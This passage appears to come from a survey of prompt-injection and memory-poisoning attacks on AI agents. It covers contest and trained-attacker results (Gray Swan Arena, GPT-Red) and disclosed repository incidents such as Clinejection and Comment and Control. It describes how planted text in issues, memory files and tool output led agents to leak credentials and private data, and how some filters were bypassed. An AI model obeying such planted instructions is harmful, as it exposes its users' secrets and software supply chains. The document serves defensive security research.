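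To test the later stages fairly, the researchers placed poisoned memories in every model's store. When a related request retrieved one, GPT-5.5 acted on it 79% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 60% of the time. Sonnet's main protection was that it tended not to save the memory, which would not help if the text got into the store some other way. The full attack, from planting the memory to acting on it, succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model, when the later request was related to the memory, and at most 5% of the time when it was unrelated.

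After an automated search refined a warning in its system prompt, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of planted preferences and beliefs, down from 95.0%. When the researchers adapted the attack to this warning, the share rose to 64.6%. They also took 25 attacks that had worked in their own tests and tried them on the live web versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Each product stored 24 of the 25 false memories. Successful attacks can therefore carry over to real products, but 24 out of 25 is not a typical success rate, because the researchers only tried attacks that had already worked.

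#### The memory system matters as much as the model

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw wrote the planted instruction to memory in 34% of cases on average, and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, the instruction affected a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

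Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' design. Hermes saves to memory more freely and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for it. They tested only one model, and for email, chat and web tasks they gave the agent the hostile text directly instead of having the agent fetch it, so the exact rates may not hold in real use.

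They also tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best caught 84% of attacks that contained an obvious instruction but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Attacks of the second kind are harder to detect because they may contain no command, as with a false statement about who sets the deadlines.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text over many sessions. It joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 runs, added hostile text to one tool output, and compared five memory systems. The systems differed widely on the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and again when part of the experiment was repeated on three other 2026 models.

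In runs that stayed within one type of work, four of the five memory systems stored the planted text at least 97% of the time. Retrieval rates varied much more, with Graphiti returning the text in 33% of later tasks and A-MEM in 90%. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in between 8% and 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. When the researchers optimised the attack for each system, this rose to between 9% and 46%.

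These experiments show how a single-session test can miss attacks that take effect later. With Graphiti, the optimised attack succeeded immediately in only 4.3% of runs, but in 30% of runs the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in a later task. Some of the gap arises because the agent had several later tasks in which to fail, but the rate per later task was still 9.3%, about twice the immediate rate.

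After about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation had filled the memory, the attack influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks. The rate for Letta, which had been the highest in the earlier experiment, fell to zero, so a test with an empty memory may exaggerate the danger. With Memora, however, the agent still pursued the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of runs, which a test with only one later task may miss.

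An agent can also copy planted text into new memory entries when it acts on the text and saves a record of what it did. In A-MEM, even without optimisation, about 40% of the retrievals that returned planted text included an entry created or altered after the original attack, so deleting the first bad entry would not have cleaned up those runs.

#### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without getting the model to save anything. In their demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up an untrusted project and approved the installation of its software packages. One package's installation script rewrote the agent's memory files and settings. Claude Code then loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as trusted instructions.

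The change persisted across projects, sessions and restarts. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret access key, it recommended putting the key in the project's shared source code and gave no warning. One of the researchers calls the finding MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. In response to Cisco's report, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50. Anthropic also told Cisco that it treats the user's account on the machine, and any scripts running under it, as fully trusted. It said users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

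Anthropic has a point about the entry route, since malicious installation scripts are an old problem and one that can rewrite these files can already do a lot of damage. Poisoning the memory makes the attack persistent and harder to recognize, because the bad advice comes from a tool the user trusts. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes the poisoned memory as also able to spread across users and subagents, but Cisco's own account demonstrates persistence on one user's machine and mentions spread to teammates only as a risk.

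MemoryTrap shows that testing only what a model itself saves can miss vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored planted memories but often acted on them, so an agent like it could do well on such a test and still be vulnerable to a script that edits its files.

### From one agent to another

In some systems, one agent might read the calendar and send a summary to another that maintains the project plan. If the summary includes the guest's request, the second agent receives it from the first and may have no sign that a stranger wrote it. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier work in which models complied with malicious requests from other agents even though they resisted identical direct injections. Testing each agent only with hostile email or web pages would miss this weakness.

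*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured 14 attack routes in a system of six agents built to resemble one in production. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's architecture reduced this to 4.2%. The result suggests that checks at the boundaries between agents are worth testing, but a system with a different arrangement of agents could have different weak points.

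*Mind Viruses* (2026) uses a test that could show whether planted text keeps spreading after the first transfer. Two agents exchange messages, and each keeps files that survive when its conversation resets. The researchers count a new agent as infected only if its files contain both the idea and directions likely to make it spread the idea again, so an agent that only repeats a hostile message once would not count. They then pair the newly infected agents with fresh ones and repeat the process.

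Studies of "self-spreading" attacks measure different things. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reviews several of them. Some found that attacks spread through direct messages or automatically indexed email, while an experiment with social posts completed one cycle but did not reach a second agent beyond it. One transfer is enough reason to test the boundary between two agents, but it does not show that an outbreak would sustain itself.

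*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether one agent would leak a secret in a group chat and whether others would repeat it. The group chat is a useful test design, but the results are weak evidence about the agents that companies use now. The study used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 2024, and the part that arranged agents in a hierarchy had only five trials.

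### What a chain test has to record

*MemPoison* (2026) criticises evaluations that report only an overall success rate, because that rate doesn't show where a failure began or how it spread. A tester needs a record that connects the planted text to its eventual effect. The table shows what such a record could look like if the calendar example continued into a later session, in which the user asks for an email telling a supplier the deadline.

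| Action | Source that influenced it | Permission used | Did the user's task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tomorrow's entries | The user's request | Read the calendar | Yes |
| Open the project plan | The guest's calendar entry | Read documents | No |
| Change the deadline | The guest's calendar entry | Edit documents | No |
| Save a note of the new deadline | The guest's entry, through the edited plan | Write to memory | No |
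| Email the deadline to the supplier in a later session | The saved note | Send email | Yes |

The last column shows the steps at which the agent had more authority than its task required. If the agent had not had permission to edit documents while listing meetings, it could not have changed the plan, whatever the model did with the guest's text. The column does not flag the email to the supplier, because the user asked for that email and the permission to send it was appropriate. Only the source column shows that the date came from an outsider.

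Several works recommend parts of this record. Dash and colleagues want each memory entry to record its origin, so that the agent can treat material from outsiders with more caution. For systems with several agents, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable record of every handoff from the source data to the final effect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that testers should record which agent or function called which, as well as where the text travelled. A coordinating agent can be led to make an unsafe call even if each agent would refuse the malicious request, and a log of messages alone might not show this.

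Searching the logs for the attacker's exact words can miss an injection, because agents summarise and rewrite what they read. Yang and colleagues compared the memory before and after the attack and had a language model classify each match as exact, reworded or partial. ZwillGen advises keeping the prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps and configuration changes, so that others can reproduce a finding. Configuration changes are easy to overlook, but they were part of the attack in MemoryTrap.

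Even a complete log shows only the order of events, so a chain test still needs control runs with a harmless calendar entry. The control runs should use the same tools, permissions and starting memory as the attacked runs.

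## Public competitions and trained attack models

Adaptive tests need skilled attackers, and there are two main ways to get them in large numbers. Contest organisers pay crowds of people to compete, and AI companies and universities train language models to attack other models. Both methods have produced thousands of working injections. In November 2026, two groups of researchers argued that the variety of attacks matters more than their number.

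### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Several examples in earlier sections come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan ran for three weeks in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

The Arena followed a larger contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, with about 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes. Roughly 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest, but the similar rates don't show whether security improved, because the models and scenarios were different. Most Arena scenarios also counted an attack only if the agent's reply concealed it.

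In each Arena scenario, the organisers wrote the conversation up to the point of attack and left one gap in an outside source for the participant to fill. An attack had to make the agent take the forbidden action, and in most cases the agent's reply also had to score above 7 out of 10 on each of one to three criteria. The organisers took that threshold from earlier contests without tuning it on the new data. They hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant so that nobody could single out a particular company.

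Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models and also varied with the kind of agent. Computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard, had rates between those of the other two kinds.

| Kind of agent | Scenarios | Where the attacker could write | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Fields such as a message or a review | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Advertisements and sidebars | 3.13% |
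| Coding | 15 | Comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions | 2.51% |

The coding figure is weak evidence that coding agents are safer. Dziemian and colleagues took those conversations from real coding sessions and suggest that they may resemble the data companies use in safety training. The averages also hide differences between models. Most models did worst in tool use, but attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%), as did attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%). A single overall rate could mislead a team choosing a model for a browser agent.

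General ability was no better a predictor of how often attacks succeeded. Across the models, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

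#### Which attacks carry over

After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could try a winning attack on several models during the contest, which may have inflated these transfer rates, but that wouldn't explain why the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 transferred so much better than those that beat Qwen3 VL.

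Testers who build a collection of attacks should therefore include as many as they can that worked on the most resistant models. This is hard to do with public data, because the 95 attacks the organisers released had all worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. An agent built on a leading closed model would probably pass a replay of that set, and the team would learn almost nothing.

A few people also strongly influenced the results. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which misrepresented the conversation as a simulation and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so the 8,648 successes include many near-copies. Successes on each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, but because of the near-copies, this could mean either that participants kept finding new weaknesses or that they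 kept reusing old ones.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes contests as useful mainly for learning about models that already resist known attacks. CAISI helped design the analysis and received the attack data to improve its own tests.

The contest's other limits made attacks easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants could see the conversation, unlike most real attackers, but they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. The replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it, so the contest may have made some models look weaker than they were in normal use.

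#### IPI Black

Gray Swan launched a successor, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Black, on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, over seven times the Arena's total, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week through 2 November. The results do not appear to be public as of early December 2026.

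The prizes may have grown because the work has become much harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The leading participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

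### How OpenAI trains GPT-Red

A company that can't find enough skilled people can train a model to take their place. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that it trained to find prompt injections and uses to strengthen its other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that it learns through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The attacker and a group of defending models train at the same time. Each round has five steps:

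1. The training program picks a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as stealing simulated private data. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, examines the result and revises the attack.
3. Automatic checks reject any final attack that breaks the rules. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The program inserts a valid attack into the defender's task, and the defender carries on working.
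5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.

The rules matter because a model rewarded for successful attacks will cheat if it can, for instance by changing parts of the system that no outsider could reach. GPT-Red is allowed to alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the agent. It still has an advantage over outsiders because it can query the defender repeatedly and often has access to the probability the defender gave each token, which is rarely available to someone attacking a finished product.

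Step 2 makes better use of a limited number of attempts. In an experiment with another OpenAI model as the attacker, the attacker succeeded more often when it revised one attack after each response than when it made the same number of unrelated attempts. Two tests of fifty attempts can therefore differ greatly in depth, depending on whether the attacker learned from earlier attempts.

Early versions trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow class of attack. Training against many defenders, each with different weaknesses, produced more varied attacks. The final run used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same kind of training on a production model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented training run for safety.

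#### GPT-Red and human attackers

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a private copy of the Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target, compared with 13% for humans. The human figure is probably the success rate of a typical human attack. Wallace and colleagues say the comparison is between average success rates, and found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. The 13% cannot be the share of scenarios that humans broke collectively, because participants in the Arena itself broke at least 35% of the scenarios on every model.

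On that reading, GPT-Red is far better than a typical participant making one attempt, but the figures do not show that it beats the whole crowd. Participants also had 13 anonymous models to divide their time among, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

Two other tests were closer to ordinary red teaming. In one, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. In the other, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order, by impersonating an administrator. The practice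 matters because few outsiders would have an accurate simulation of their target.

#### What training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, then tested its resistance. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the copy of the Arena, less than 4% of its attempts succeeded, a lower rate than against any earlier model in the comparison. After a person corrected one grading error, the success rate of the human attacks from the Arena was zero. GPT-5.6 did less well on the strongest attacks and on types of task that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between just over half and 89% of those attacks, depending on the set. Faulty grading accounts for some of the failures.

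These figures all describe the same model, but a buyer who saw only the first or second would get a much better impression of it than one who saw the last. The perfect score on human attacks is the least informative for someone worried about new attacks, because those attacks were fixed and had been written for 2025 models. The other tests are more demanding, but OpenAI used GPT-Red for them as well as for training GPT-5.6, so any kind of attack that GPT-Red tends not to try would be missing from both the training and the tests. Keeping whole types of task out of training only partly helps, because the attacker is still the same. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation.

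### More attacks or more kinds of attack

Developers often judge an automated attacker by its success rate, assuming that more successes will supply better training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with two published tools that train attack models, RL-Hammer and the newer PISmith. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer to test defences more thoroughly.

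PISmith and RL-Hammer both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in the same 560 practice cases. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, each to resist one of the collections. They tested both copies with three kinds of attack absent from both copies' training and recorded the highest success rate among the three.

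The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its highest rate was 47.5% (19 of 40 cases), compared with 27.5% (11 of 40) for the other copy. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour recorded in advance.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after PISmith's attacks |
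|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap, of eight cases, is large. The others are one or two cases. Even a gap of eight would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two copies were equally vulnerable and their results independent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on an untrained Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore measure failure on known weak spots, and little can be inferred from them about how often the model would fail in general.

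#### Why a larger collection might not help

He and his colleagues think the tools produce repetitive attacks. Once an attack model finds a method that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn rewards by reusing it in case after case. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their attacker could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

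To check this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced these descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies accounted for a set of attacks that neither tool had produced. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score should have risen as its collection of attacks grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the early stages.

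This is good evidence that both collections were repetitive, but weaker evidence about why one led to a worse defence. Repetition alone would explain why thousands of extra attacks didn't help, but not why they made the defence worse. A more direct experiment would be to train copies of a model on sets of attacks that are equal in size but differ in variety.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) offers some support. It cites earlier work in which adding attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. It also describes a case from Anthropic in which training Claude to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in. A team that retested only the tool results would have recorded an improvement.

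PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives its attack model an extra reward when a working attack uses a strategy not on the list. Its scores rose to about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B. PIPETTE also trains the defending model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers that revised their attempts about 250 times succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 cases, depending on the model. Qwen3-4B's completion rate on ordinary tasks also rose slightly, from 61.86% to 64.95%.

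Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama-8B's success rate on ordinary tasks from 40.21% to 15.46%. The trained model was hijacked in only six of 40 cases, but it failed too many ordinary tasks to be of much use to a company.

#### Measuring variety

A red team could report how many kinds of attack it tried and how many worked. Damianakis and Psounis do this with a catalogue of 34 techniques for constructing an injection. Their tool, AutoPI, uses a language model with no special training and can refine one strong attack or try every technique in turn. They ran both versions on AgentDojo with 529 attempts per scenario. Refining one attack broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while trying every technique broke 42.9% but found 31 that worked.

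The first approach better shows whether a determined attacker can get through. The second is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix, and it exposes weaknesses that a high success rate can hide. But its count depends on the catalogue and on a language model labelling each attack correctly.

Damianakis and Psounis also quote a result from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. An adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios, but in 64% when the testers restricted it to one technique, a form of spoofing. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently did not use it enough. Even an adaptive test can badly understate a weakness if the attacker uses its attempts on other techniques. Google now rewards its automated attacker for new techniques rather than new wording.

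### Results for recent models

AI companies publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table shows some 2026 results for which the number of attempts is known. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, those for Gray Swan's benchmark from ThreatCluster's *Claude Opus 5 Achieves 2% Success Rate Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, and those for adaptive attacks on coding agents from Digital Applied (2026). All three sources took their figures from Anthropic's system cards.

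| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
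| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tool use, adaptive attacks | 150 | 40% of scenarios |

The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 ranged from zero to more than three-quarters, depending on the setting and the number of attempts, so a single number for a model can mean little. The safeguards lowered the rate, but attackers with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time in the graphical interface.

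Comparisons within each pair of Claude models are more informative because both models faced the same kind of test. They suggest that Anthropic's newer models resist injection considerably better. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5 in June, had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Gemini row is not comparable with the Claude rows because the companies used different scenarios and attackers.

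The meaning of Fable 5's 0.41% also depends on the denominator. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 attempts per scenario would average 0.82 successes per scenario, and could eventually have succeeded in many of them. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, the model almost never failed.

OpenAI's recent models failed more often against indirect prompt injection than against direct injection. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, and more often when attacks arrived through tools. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect, or about one failure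 in 10,000 attacks and one in 35. The indirect figure is more relevant to an agent that reads strangers' email.

Readers also need to know whether a result measures resistance to prompt injection or to jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get help the model is supposed to refuse. OpenAI used its latest automated attackers on GPT-6 Astra and reported a large improvement in resistance to jailbreaks. A model that reliably refuses such users can still follow instructions planted in content it reads.

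Outside tests of current models are less common. Damianakis and Psounis attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model than those in the table, in 97 AgentDojo scenarios. AutoPI succeeded in six, two trained attackers in five each, and the benchmark's fixed attack alone in four. A lead of one scenario is too small to show reliably which attacker is best. Haiku 5.5 was much harder to hijack than the study's open-weight model, against which AutoPI succeeded in most scenarios.

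### People and trained models compared

Human attackers are cheap if only prizes are counted. The Arena paid less than $5 per successful attack, and the earlier contest less than $3. These sums leave out staff, the platform and the cost of running the models, and the much larger prize fund for IPI Black suggests that the price is rising. With a trained attack model, most of the cost may be upfront. Few organisations could afford the training run that GPT-Red needed, but smaller attack models need far less. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training the strongest rival to AutoPI takes about 78 hours on one graphics processor. That rival succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios on an open-weight model, against 68.2% for the better version of AutoPI at equal total cost. Training therefore gave a higher success rate but not more variety, since no rival found more than 22 working techniques.

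It is harder to judge whether trained attackers find anything new. Wallace and colleagues say that one class of attack, text that imitates the target's own reasoning, was new when GPT-Red discovered it. But Dziemian and colleagues list a strategy with the same description in 13,878 entries to the Arena, where it had the highest success rate of any strategy. GPT-Red may well have found it independently, and its versions may have been more elaborate, but people were already using the basic idea in 2025. People may also notice an entry point that the designers forgot, whereas GPT-Red attacks the place and pursues the goal that its training program sets.

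Trained attack models are much easier to use repeatedly than a crowd of human competitors. A company can save a copy and run it against every new version of an agent with the same number of attempts and the same information. Contest organisers can't repeat a test this exactly, because people learn between contests, lose interest or move to other work. However, developers will eventually train their models to resist a saved attacker, and a falling success rate may then show only that the attacker is out of date. Google uses human red teams alongside other internal and external programmes to look for new attacks on its office software, and a similar mix of methods seems sensible. A team could run a saved attacker after each change and, before a major release, pay skilled people to look for attacks it misses.

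Both kinds of result usually come from organisations with a stake in them. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 to resist it and published the scores. Anthropic chooses which tests appear in its system cards, although it uses an outside benchmark and has warned that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Contests are more independent, but not fully. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the Arena paper, AI companies helped pay for the contest, and Kahn names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as clients of Gray Swan.

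The Arena had some protection against favouritism. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and two government institutes received the full data. Amazon helped to design the scenarios, but 51% of the replayed attacks still worked on its Nova 1 Premier. A developer's own test has neither safeguard unless the developer arranges it, for example by giving an outside group the same access to the model that its own attacker had and letting that group publish its findings.

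## Reported attacks on agents that work in code repositories

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in most public software projects, and in a growing number of them an agent reads it first. A workflow, a file of automated steps stored with the code, starts the agent in response to events such as a new issue. The agent works on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Microsoft, which has studied the security of these set-ups, says the runner may also hold a token that can be used to change the repository, credentials for cloud services, and tokens for publishing the finished software. A hijacked agent could therefore affect software that other people install.

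Coding agents had the lowest attack success rate of the three kinds of agents in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, but the Arena's scripted conversations did not include a live release process. Several disclosed cases show what an attacker can reach when there is a live release process.

### A public issue and a private repository

The security company Invariant Labs published an early case, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, in May 2025. Its researchers connected Claude Desktop to a GitHub account through GitHub's own MCP server. The account had several private repositories and one public repository, where anyone could open an issue. The researchers planted an issue in the public repository, then asked the agent to look at its open issues. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the private repositories and opened a public pull request that revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary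 and a plan to move to South America.

This agent ran on the user's computer, but the attack entered and left through a repository. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

The account described a demonstration, and no tool in it was faulty. The agent had access to every repository at once, so Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product enforces. In August 2025, GitHub began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets, and gave prompt injection as one reason (GitHub, 2025). Such a check can stop access keys, which have a recognisable format, but not salaries, which have none. Tests of this defence should include both kinds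 of private information.

### Triage agents that anyone can start

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes a weakness that the security company Aikido found in several projects' workflows. One was in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent, where a Gemini model sorted new issues. The workflow copied each issue's title and body into the model's prompt. The agent held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests. It could run only a few commands, but one of them edited issues, which was enough to publish the secrets. Aikido demonstrated this on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido also says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it does not name them, and it sells a scanner for the problem.

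The same pattern put the users of Cline, another coding agent, at risk. Cline's developers added a triage agent to their repository on 21 December 2025 and let any GitHub user start it by opening an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan writes in *Clinejection* that the agent could run commands, write files and browse the web. The agent's job had a token with few permissions, and the only secret it directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's models. But it shared a build cache (a store of downloaded files) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who planted files in the cache could steal the nightly job's publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's production releases.

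Khan reproduced the first step in a copy of the repository and reported the problem on 1 January 2026. He received no useful reply and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow that day, stopped using the cache in its release jobs and replaced its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish a version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw, the autonomous agent that MITRE later studied.

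SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that this version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. An attacker could have used the same access to deliver something much more harmful.

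The release reached real users. A prompt injection probably caused the credential theft behind it, but this has not been proven. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan announced it, then used the triage agent to steal the credentials. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February and considers the triage agent the most obvious way in. But SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token.

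### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that the same pattern of attack worked on agents from three vendors. Guan's account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), covers two agents that a workflow can start automatically and one that starts only when a maintainer assigns it an issue. In each case the agent published the stolen credentials on GitHub, so the attacker needed no other server.

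| Agent | Where the outsider wrote | What the agent leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token, posted as a review finding | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | A Gemini key, posted as a public comment | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
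| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, in a file attached to a pull request | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

The Claude attack works only on projects that have relaxed GitHub's default rule, which withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks. Guan says such projects exist but does not say how many.

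Copilot had the most protection. GitHub had filtered secrets out of the agent's command line, scanned its changes for credentials and restricted its network access. Guan got past all three because the filter did not cover other processes on the same machine, the scanner missed encoded credentials, and the firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub. The attack was in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display, so the maintainer who assigned the issue could not have seen it on the page. An agent that reads the raw text still receives it.

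The first two fixes changed little about what the agents were allowed to do. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google's agent kept the same tools and that the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different wording, though Guan had not attempted a full bypass. Anthropic said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". All three companies paid bounties, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none published an advisory, so projects on older versions may not have known they needed to update.

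Microsoft soon found a related gap in Claude Code GitHub Action, a more general agent than the security reviewer. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands and removed secrets from its environment, but the tool that reads files ran outside this protection and could still reach the Anthropic key. Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant system files within a week. An hour of automated testing from the outside had found nothing useful. Microsoft's researchers succeeded only after they gave the action's source code to the AI model helping them, so a short test without the source code may miss a serious flaw.

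### How often attackers try

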